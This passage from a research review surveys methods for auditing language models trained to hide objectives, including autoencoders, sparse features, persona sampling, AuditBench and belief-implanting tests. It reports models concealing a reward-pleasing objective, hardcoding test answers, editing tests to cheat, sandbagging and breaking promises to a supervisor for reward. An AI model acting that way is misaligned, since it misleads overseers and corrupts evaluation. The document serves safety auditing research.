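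Interpretability tools and a semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning, mattered most for winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the earlier agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model and failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. They worry that the first SAE worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating data. An agent would look up which features were active and read the passages that activated them most strongly, and those passages would be about the Oxford study.

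Searching with an SAE feature still has an advantage over ordinary search, because the model's own activity supplies the query. Someone searching a huge corpus has to think of typing "reward model", but a feature that is active at every assistant token leads to the right documents without that guess. The SAE's success does depend on someone having put those documents in its training data. The transcoder behind the results on Haiku's features also had such documents in its training data.

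A developer can train an SAE on all its own data, so the method's dependence on training data doesn't rule out its use in an internal audit. The dependence is a more serious problem for an outsider who has only the weights. It is also a serious problem when no document describes the objective, since an SAE mainly learns concepts that appear often and directly in its training text.

### Turning activations into sentences

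In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in plain English instead of breaking it into a fixed set of features. An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model being studied. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor predicts the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

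If h is the activation, z the verbalizer's text and AR(z) the reconstructor's attempt, training minimises the average squared distance

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

The reconstructor learns from its errors by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and earns more when the reconstruction is closer. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

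where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early experiments the text became gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of what a model reading a given passage might be thinking about. A further penalty then kept the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries.

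An NLA's explanations can also be false. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the explanation may include a false claim that the passage mentions a particular king. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the explanations for their themes.

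This advice is a problem for the Haiku audit, because the name of the Oxford study is the type of detail that deserves suspicion. The conversation never mentions the study, so investigators need another way to check the claim that the model is thinking about it. They can't compare the claim with the text, as they could compare a claim about a king with the passage.

### What the agents found with them

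For the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that contained none of the invented documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it lacked knowledge of the original game. They told it to find the root cause of the target's misalignment and as many resulting behaviours as it could. The auditor therefore had the information that something was wrong and that the oddities had a common source, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not have.

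They varied which parts of the training data the agent could search:

| Data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining corpus only | No benefit, because search alone already worked well | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data | More wins than without it | No reliable improvement |

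In a typical successful run without any data, the agent got the model to behave oddly, such as by putting chocolate in a recipe, and ran the NLA on each token of the answer. Some of the explanations, most often those at the assistant token, attributed the behaviour to "known reward model biases" or something similar. With the generic SAE, agents found features for single biases, including chocolate in recipes, but not a feature for reward-model bias in general.

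With the Haiku model, agents that weren't told the objective got no reliable help from a generic SAE. This weakens the suggestion by Sheshadri and colleagues that SAEs might be useful in audits even if they have not been trained on the model's data. Their evidence was feature 30277, which they found when they already knew the objective. The two experiments used different models and different SAEs, so a blind audit of the Llama replication could still turn out better.

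Agents that could search only the pretraining corpus did better than agents that could search the full data. Those with the full data seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, and spent most of their time searching there. Those with only the pretraining corpus often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as almost a distraction from this strategy.

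A quick search of the training corpus is a valid way to win the game, but it doesn't show what the model learned from the documents. The same search would succeed on a copy of Haiku that was trained on them and still gave normal recipes. It also benefits from the artificial design, since the corpus contains an explanation of the model's behaviour that the obvious keyword finds.

The researchers also gave the NLA some help by placing it just before the middle of the network, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located a reward-model feature. For their general evaluations, they placed NLAs two-thirds of the way through. An NLA trained there often mentioned specific biases but not the terms related to reward models, so an auditor who followed the usual practice would probably have found the chocolate bias but not the explanation for it.

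*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a verbalizer that receives activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at once. It did about as well as the single-layer version, or better, on the paper's tests. With such a tool, investigators may not have to guess the right layer in advance.

Deciding when to stop training is harder. Mentions of reward models in the Haiku explanations generally increased during training, but they also spiked about halfway through for reasons the researchers don't understand. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their test scores rose early in training, but some then stayed flat or declined while reconstruction kept improving. They suspect that text useful for reconstruction had started to crowd out text useful to an auditor. Researchers who already know the objective can choose a good stopping point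 by counting how often the explanations mention it, but a real auditor can't do this because the objective is unknown.

### Reading the activations or remembering the documents

The verbalizer used on Haiku started as a copy of Haiku, so it had also learned about the Oxford study before it was trained on any generic text. When it mentions the study, it may be describing the activation or repeating what it had already learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the copy has implicit knowledge of the documents, and interpret their result as drawing out that knowledge.

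Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two older methods in which one language model, the verbalizer, describes another's activations, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They trained a target model on biographies of invented people, with made-up details such as favourite foods and sports. A verbalizer that had not seen the biographies recovered none of these facts from the target's activations.

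Li and colleagues then trained a verbalizer on similar biographies and paired it with two targets, one that had learned about the invented people and one that hadn't. A verbalizer that faithfully translates activations should do much worse with the second. The method that trains its verbalizer to answer questions about activations averaged 24% accuracy over six attributes with the first target and 27% with the second. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of the right answers may have been guesses, but even a guess from an invented list draws on the verbalizer's own training text.

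Neither of these older methods has a reconstructor to check the text, so the result doesn't automatically apply to NLAs. The layer results are also evidence against pure recitation. The NLA placed later in the network started as a copy of Haiku too, with the same memorized information, yet it did not produce the reward-model terms. Something in the earlier activations must have helped produce them. It could be a full representation of reward-model bias, or a fainter cue that the copy fills in from memory.

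Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can sometimes reveal a secret that their own weights don't contain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve models that had been trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The verbalizers came from the original models, which had no such secret. Applied unchanged to the secretive versions, they stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions. This doesn't completely rule out that the verbalizers inferred the word from hints in the text the model was reading or writing.

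The same approach would be a good control for Haiku. Researchers could train an NLA on the ordinary Haiku model, which never saw the documents, and apply it to the version with the planted objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a model, although they didn't study this carefully. If the NLA's verbalizer still mentioned reward-model biases at the assistant token, it couldn't be repeating the Oxford documents.

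A developer could go further and describe only what training changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the version trained to keep a word secret, and gave the difference to the verbalizer. This recovered the secret word for most of their test models. Doing the same subtraction for Haiku should also remove much of the NLA output that would appear for any chatbot, including ordinary mentions of training and feedback.

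Copying is not necessarily a fault if the aim is to discover what a model has learned but doesn't disclose, because a copy that discloses more is useful. But the agents' success "without training data" then means only that they couldn't search the documents themselves, since they could still query a model trained on them.

### What counted as a win

The other weak point in the NLA result is the grading rule. A report can be graded a success for showing that the model knows of its biases as a documented phenomenon, even if it never shows that the model pursues approval.

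Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted the rule from the earlier agents' grader. They thought that grader gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to correct this, adjusted the new grader until it agreed with two of the authors on 22 reports, and then froze it. This procedure is sensible, and the clause applies to SAEs as well. Still, an NLA explanation that labels a recipe as a case of "known reward model biases" fits the new clause almost exactly. The auditor and its tools also changed, so these win rates can't be compared with the earlier 13% and 42%.

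Some evidence also suggests that NLAs report what a model represents better than they identify what caused its behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether it had caused the error. They then asked a judge to work this out from the NLA's explanation. Scores stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the NLA helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

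Whether Haiku pursues approval is a question of that type. It asks whether the chocolate would disappear if reward models stopped liking it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a more general objection. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text can still be wrong about what the activation does. A phrase like "known reward model biases" might reliably identify the state Haiku is in when it starts a reply, and so score well, whether or not that state affects the recipes.

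NLA explanations can be tested by intervention. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's explanation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to Opus's activations at a single token made odd answers more common, and did so more than a random change. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup reliably through the public API.

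The same edit would work well on Haiku. One could rewrite an explanation that links chocolate to what reward models like so that it says they dislike chocolate, then check whether the model still includes it. A model that pursues approval should leave chocolate out, while one that includes it only out of habit should change little. Šekrst and Geld would point out that such an edit may act like an extra instruction in the prompt rather than reveal a belief the model already had. A second edit, saying that food critics dislike chocolate, would help show whether the model follows any stated preference or responds specifically to what reward models like.

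### Speaking as someone other than the assistant

Some methods need no access to the network's internals. They rely on the possibility that concealment training taught the model to hide its objective when playing the Assistant, but not in every other role.

In user persona sampling, an investigator asks the model a question and, after it answers, has it write the user's next message. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user "will just totally spill the beans". Before its concealment training, the Llama replication was asked about its hidden goal, and its answer denied having one but included the statement that July has 31.0 days. The user message it then generated complained about the unnecessary decimals and mentioned studies showing that AI models do this.

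In third person sampling, the investigator gives the model ordinary prose to continue. The published example describes the assistant behaving strangely, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and stops just before naming the root cause. The investigator must have noticed at least one symptom but does not need to know its cause.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that in the original Haiku model, 1.2% of user persona samples and 11.4% of third person samples revealed information about reward-model biases. Even these low rates are useful because an investigator can draw many samples with little compute. The chance of at least one revealing answer is about 70% after 100 user persona samples and about 91% after 20 third person samples. The investigator still has to recognise the revealing answer among many that give other explanations.

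In the replication, both methods worked until the concealment training and then almost completely stopped working. With third person sampling, the contrast between the two models is clear, since a true rate of 11.4% would almost never give a result near zero in 100 samples. The contrast is unclear with user persona sampling, because a model with Haiku's rate of 1.2% would produce no revealing answers in 100 samples about 30% of the time.

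After its concealment training, the Llama model continued the chocolate passage by explaining that the AI was trying to satisfy its users. The training had only rewarded the model for hiding its objective in conversations, but it also hid the objective in plain text about an assistant. An investigator therefore can't rely on a model concealing its objective in only one role. If these methods find nothing, that is weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

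Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, used access to the weights to give the Llama replication an "honest persona", a small add-on that they switch on after the model has answered to review the answer. They trained it to review many kinds of misbehaviour, but gave it no examples of the planted biases. The model never admitted to any misbehaviour without the add-on. The best version of the add-on flagged 96.6% of the answers that contained a planted bias and passed 95.3% of those that didn't. Another version, whose training left out reward hacking, sycophancy and related topics, scored 96.3% and 95.6%.

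Many of the written reviews gave a reason, for example that the reward model favours answers with country populations in brackets, and some named the Oxford study. Dietz and colleagues also switched the persona on in an empty conversation and told it to talk about itself. In many cases it replied that it had reward-model biases and listed some. The add-on in *Introspection Adapters*, by contrast, never got the same Llama model to name the objective behind its behaviours.

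The accuracy figures are a weaker test of discovery than the empty conversation, because the persona's instructions point it towards a type of problem. The oddities can also be noticed without knowledge of the biases, since an ordinary Llama model that had no information about them flagged 46.1% of the same answers. Testing an ordinary Llama with the same reviewer training would show how much of the remaining gap comes from practice at reviewing, but that comparison is missing.

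Even a perfect score would leave the model's motive uncertain. The network was trained on the Oxford documents, so the persona can recognise chocolate in a finished recipe as something on the list. When it writes that it included something "because my reward model favors" such things, it may be recalling why it wrote the answer or inventing a plausible reason afterwards. Researchers could test this by giving it a chocolate soup recipe written by a person and presenting the recipe as the model's own. If the persona still claimed it had added the chocolate to please its reward model, its confessions would reveal little about why it acts, because it could produce them just from what it knows about reward models.

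## Do the lessons hold for other planted behaviours and for objectives nobody planted?

Haiku and the Llama replication both learned from documents that explain their odd behaviour, which made them easier to investigate. Training data seldom explains real flaws, so methods that work on these two models might fail on others.

### Fifty-six models with other secrets

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the context. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

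They planted each behaviour in two ways. One set of models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others learned from 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. In a post about the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on demonstrations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, while those trained on documents confessed on about 51%.

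To stop the models from confessing, the researchers used an automated attacker to draw out confessions and had another model rewrite the answers so that they revealed nothing. They used plain fine-tuning to train half the models to imitate the rewritten answers, and trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2%. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gives 56 models.

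An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and it could also chat with the model in every run. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. This rule is generous, so the success rates are not comparable with those from the Haiku audits.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools needed no access to the network's internals. Text completion reached 58.0%, user persona sampling 53.2%, and prefilling, which forces the first words of the model's reply, 51.6%. In all three, a second language model wrote a varied batch of prompts and gave the agent the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same methods scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat.

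The 58.0% is an average over very different models. On those trained on documents, text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after plain concealment training and 82.6% after KTO. The four groups of models are equal in size, so the average on models trained on demonstrations must be about

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 ≈ 31%

The five tools that use the network's internals also depended on the type of model:

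| Source of the behaviour | Concealment training | Average effect of adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Plain fine-tuning | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Plain fine-tuning | Success stayed at about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | Success fell by 3.8 points |

The most likely explanation for the difference between the first two rows is that three of the five tools, including the SAE, read the model's activations on 50 generic prompts, which need not trigger the behaviour. These tools can only detect a behaviour if training on it also changes the activations in unrelated conversations. Training on documents is likely to cause such a change, because every document describes the same behaviour in words. Demonstrations show the behaviour without naming it, and the ordinary conversations in that training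 set teach the model when not to show it. However, the experiment changed both the format of the training data and the share of ordinary text, so it can't show which mattered more.

Haiku's feature for the Oxford study is a mark of this kind, since it is active at nearly every assistant token. Searching for features that are almost always active may therefore work well on models trained on text about their own behaviour, and poorly on models trained only to carry it out.

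### Why good evidence went unused

One version of PRISM-4 is sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. The agent investigated the model that learned this from documents and had plain concealment training, and it identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. The features revealed only the topic, and the agent had to learn the model's position from its answers.

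If the SAE made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise less than 1% of the time. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, and SAEs gave little overall benefit on any type of model. Prompting also worked better than the SAE on this model. Text completion and prefilling with machine-written prompts each exposed the bias in 15 of 16 runs. *Pando* (2026) uses the term "elicitation confounder" for the general problem that success in an audit is hard to credit to interpretability if prompting alone can recover the secret.

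Agents often failed even when their tools produced useful evidence. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, agents never used it. When they could prefill the model's response, they often chose opening words it would probably have written anyway. Other tools produced misleading evidence. Steering a model towards honesty made it report faults it didn't have, and agents followed these false leads so often that their success rate fell to 22.3%.

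Agents also failed to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. One model writes code that passes tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That is a good clue, and its meaning is easy to see in hindsight, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding.

A poor score may also reflect a poor version of the tool. On the models trained on documents, the original honesty tool had a discovery rate of 35% to 39%, lower than an agent achieved without steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rate of 83% to 91% on the same models, using a new honesty direction that was extracted from better contrasting examples and applied more carefully. This makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about internal tools as a class, although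 the result doesn't cover the models trained on demonstrations.

Training may sometimes plant a behaviour too weakly to leave much to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, against criteria fixed in advance. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen did. The results above come from the Llama versions, all of which showed their behaviour more than Llama did without the added training.

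### Training a model to describe what it learned

The add-on that got the Llama replication to report 16 of its biases was an introspection adapter. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy and colleagues start from one base model M and fine-tune many copies, each with a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then train a single small set of extra weights, A, which makes every copy describe its own behaviour when asked. If Δᵢ stands for the changes that gave copy i its behaviour, x for a question and yᵢ for the correct description, the first stage of training minimises

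L(A) = −E[ log p(yᵢ | x; M + Δᵢ + A) ]

The general questions don't reveal which behaviour a copy has, and the adapter A is the same for every copy. To answer correctly, the adapter therefore has to use Δᵢ, the part that differs between copies. A second stage uses DPO to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones. The main adapter was trained on nearly 600 models across six categories of behaviour.

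On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best internal one. The current AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's lead over prompting may be much smaller than their comparison suggests. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, although its training included no models trained in these ways.

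Its main weakness is false reports. Applied to the base model, which has no planted behaviour, it tends to describe behaviours from its own training set. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, that is, to underperform deliberately. It reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from these models, and in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't sandbag. One such report multiplies the odds of sandbagging by only

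33.0 / 15.8 ≈ 2.1

For an investigator who had thought the chance was 5%, it would rise to about 10%.

The adapter's reports also depend on the mix of models it was trained on. Adding models with harmless roles to its training lowered its average rate of correctly describing AuditBench's misaligned behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples made it less likely to predict harmful behaviour. An adapter biased towards predicting harm will do well on a benchmark where every model has a concerning behaviour, but its score there is weak evidence of how it would do on an ordinary model.

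Another of their experiments comes closer to an objective nobody planted. They used each of two AuditBench models as the base for training an adapter, so the hidden behaviour was already present in every copy. Correct reports fell to 8% and 10%, from 22% and 26% when the behaviour was introduced after the adapter's training. Even 8% is useful, because these models never reported the behaviour without the adapter. But the lower rates may well be more relevant to a real audit, where the flaw could be part of the base model from the start.

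### Are planted objectives unusually easy to read?

The most serious objection to all these tests is that researchers usually plant a behaviour through brief training on one subject, which may make it unusually easy to detect. Much of the evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, in which Minder and colleagues compared each altered model with its original on unrelated text. They found hints of the training subject in the average difference in activations, then tested whether those hints were enough for an audit.

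An agent built on GPT-5 received the words that best matched the difference, along with samples of text the model produced with the difference added to its activations. The agent identified the broad objective for 91% of the 33 model organisms after asking the models at most five questions, and for 82% without asking any. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

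The passing grade was low. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent only had to say that the training concerned baking advice. When a more detailed description was required, the rates were 30% and 1%. The agent didn't need access to the training data, and the researchers had chosen the texts without knowing or caring what would trigger the behaviour. A hidden objective in a commercial model is unlikely to be this easy to find.

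The traces seem to come from the narrowness of the training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind from the broad training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. They also compared the altered chat models with the pretrained models they came from. Although this difference included all of the chat training, the agent identified the planted subject about as well as before.

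Their remedy is to mix in as much unrelated text as possible that still lets the model learn the behaviour. With equal amounts of planted and ordinary text, no agent's average grade exceeded the grade for naming the broad subject.

Wang and colleagues tried a version of this remedy and advise against mixing in chat data without good reason. In one collection of small models, those that learned from demonstrations mixed with chat data became worse at ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning looked less natural. Wang and colleagues prefer to move the trained weights part of the way back to the original ones:

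W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

where q, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the training to keep. They also found that cruder models are not always easier to read. Across 19 models, a tool called the logit lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network directly into likely next words, recovered a quirk more successfully in models that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damage to a model can hide a behaviour as well as expose it.

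The strongest support for the objection comes from Szablewski and colleagues, because their models showed each quirk at similar rates. They also used conversations written by the models with the quirks (the teachers) to train fresh models from a different family (the students). The students showed a quirk about as often as their teachers but were generally much harder to read with internal tools. The tools had evidently detected something about the teachers' training that the behaviour didn't require. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

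Finding a planted objective with an internal tool shows that the tool can work, but we can't assume it will succeed as often on a commercial model. For some tools and some models, the success rate is probably much lower.

### Are planted beliefs real beliefs?

Synthetic documents might also teach a model only to repeat claims. If Haiku repeated the claim that reward models favour chocolate without believing it, it would be a poor example of a model acting on a belief about its training. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply such documents implant a claim. It used Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in the replication, and 24 false claims that ranged from plausible news to a law of gravity with the wrong exponent.

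The researchers first tested whether the model used a claim when the prompt didn't mention it. A model trained on text saying that cakes bake at 450°F was asked to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the claim, for instance by telling the model that its recent training had included something false, or by having another model argue against it for four turns. Claims that were at least superficially plausible mostly survived both kinds of test. Stating the claim only in a prompt also changed the model's answers, but that effect often disappeared when the claim was challenged.

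The blatantly false claims were more fragile. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Results like this make it hard to give a yes-or-no answer about what a model believes.

Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller Llama model to catch implanted falsehoods, detected most of them but missed the most plausible. Its successes don't necessarily show that the model disbelieved those claims, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that.

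Nobody has run these tests on the Oxford study. I wouldn't call the belief shallow just because the study's claims are silly, since a newly reported bias in reward models doesn't flatly contradict ordinary knowledge the way an inverse cube law does. A planted case can also be only partly realistic, because the belief can work like ordinary knowledge yet leave a trace in the activations that ordinary knowledge would not.

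### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models. They ran tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, sampled 30 answers to each and had an investigator model flag anything unexpected. The investigator then edited the prompt to find the cause. In 26 of 30 answers, for example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function for generating random numbers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

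This gave the researchers thousands of causes they could check without having planted any. They asked a second agent to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, with or without one of three internal tools: SAEs, natural language autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here on either of the two models tested.

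The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The autoencoder's text explicitly stated the cause for 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The study tested natural behaviours, but it also changed the task from finding a hidden behaviour to predicting the effect of an edit, and it didn't let the agent steer or suppress anything. It therefore doesn't prove that internal tools fail because a behaviour is natural. Running the same prediction test on AuditBench models would show how much of the failure comes from the task.

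### A reward-seeking tendency in o3

Højmark and colleagues provide the best evidence about an unplanted objective resembling Haiku's. They applied their test of opposed beliefs to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training, so the results don't describe the released model. Nobody had trained these snapshots on documents about pleasing graders.

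The researchers made 36 copies of each snapshot and used synthetic documents to teach them that two parties had opposite tastes in code. The two parties were drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. The researchers measured the same gap between opposite beliefs as before, but converted each rate R to log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% can move only slightly closer to that limit.

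The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 sets of coding tasks grew from the early snapshots to the late ones. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool it needs to finish the job. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed the two.

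| Snapshot | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

This design separates motive from knowledge because both copies learn what each party wants. The two copies would act alike if this knowledge had no influence on their behaviour, or if they relied only on habit. If the model were trying to please the leadership, the difference between the copies would be reversed. Imitation is also an unlikely explanation, since the documents never describe how AI systems behave.

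"Motive" here means only whose preferences the model's behaviour follows. The test shows this, but not why the model follows them. A model might want approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid being changed, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

A less interesting explanation for the trend is that the model had favoured the grader all along, and later snapshots were simply better at absorbing or recalling the documents. The grader's gap would then grow, while the other gaps would stay near zero because the model had no preference in those cases. Højmark and colleagues considered differences in absorption and reasoning length, and concluded that neither accounts for the rise.

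### What the test lacks

With Haiku, researchers can at least compare a finding with the training record. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the o3 work, that a real model offers no such ground truth. As described earlier, their check on models trained to please a known party partly failed for the version trained to please users. They also concede that a little fine-tuning probably teaches surface patterns rather than deep preferences, so the objection to planted objectives applies to their calibration too.

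Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provide a better check. Redwood had rewarded them for code that passed automatic tests, and they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured, before and after that training, how closely each model's coding style followed the grader's supposed preferences. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for the one based on Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that reward hacking was stronger in the gpt-oss-120b model.

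A model that had only learned to edit test files would have no reason to write its loops differently when the grader's preferences changed. The argument from Haiku's verses about poems is similar, but here nobody had written the general objective into a prompt or a document. Still, Redwood's training record shows only that cheating earned reward, not that the models had come to pursue reward.

A negative result would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a new model that showed no gap might have no objective tied to its grader, or it might not have learned what the documents say. They also left out the ordinary text that Slocum and colleagues mix in, to make the new beliefs more prominent. This makes the training narrower, which is a fault in a model organism but matters less here because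 both copies get equally narrow training and the measure is the difference between them. The o3 result also comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks.

Internal evidence about reward-seeking that nobody planted has also begun to appear. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a commercial model, which reports that the model represents training environments differently depending on how easily it can exploit them, and that this distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, which is evidence that the representation influenced what the model did. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for.

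OpenAI could combine the two approaches on the o3 snapshots by finding features for the grader and suppressing them in the late copies that had learned opposite beliefs about honesty. If this shrank the 78-point difference in broken promises and suppressing unrelated features did not, the internal and behavioural evidence would support the same conclusion about an objective that nobody had planted.

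## How much should each kind of evidence count when they disagree?

A result supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first. The chocolate in Haiku's recipes is almost useless for deciding why the model behaves as it does, even though it is their most conspicuous feature. Training rewarded it, so every explanation predicts it. A verse that training never rewarded is stronger evidence, since a model with only narrow habits would seldom write one.

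### Likelihood ratios

For a result E, a hypothesis H and a rival R, Bayes' theorem gives

P(H|E) / P(R|E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|R)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 4 turns even odds into 4 to 1. The same result can have a large ratio against one rival hypothesis and a ratio of 1 against another, so the strength of a piece of evidence depends on which alternative is being considered.

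The table applies this to the three criteria. The probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Result | General objective | Separate habits | Knowledge only | Ratio against habits | Ratio against knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out biases become more frequent after training with rewards | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| A feature for reward-model biases is active when the model acts on them | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |
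| Suppressing that feature makes held-out behaviours rarer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |

The feature has a ratio of 1 against the knowledge-only hypothesis because a model that merely knows about the Oxford study would probably have such a feature too. Multiplying down the columns gives 4 × 4 × 6 = 96 against separate habits and 4 × 1 × 6 = 24 against knowledge only. If all three hypotheses started out equally probable, the general objective would end up with

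1 / (1 + 1/96 + 1/24) ≈ 0.95

Giving a general objective and narrow habits equal starting probabilities is debatable. The researchers designed the training to teach a general objective, which might justify a higher starting probability for it, but the same training also rewarded narrow habits.

### When one cause explains several results

Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if, under each hypothesis, seeing one result doesn't change the probability of the others. Otherwise each probability has to take account of the results already counted:

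P(E₁, E₂, E₃ | H) = P(E₁|H) × P(E₂|E₁, H) × P(E₃|E₁, E₂, H)

In many of the rewarded biases, the model adds something the user didn't ask for, such as a film recommendation, a reminder to vote or a question about favourite teams. A model might learn a broad habit of adding a remark to a finished answer, without any reference to reward models. That habit could produce some of the held-out behaviours. The model would also need a feature for the habit. Researchers could mistake this feature for one about reward models or include it in the group they suppress, and suppressing it would stop the remarks.

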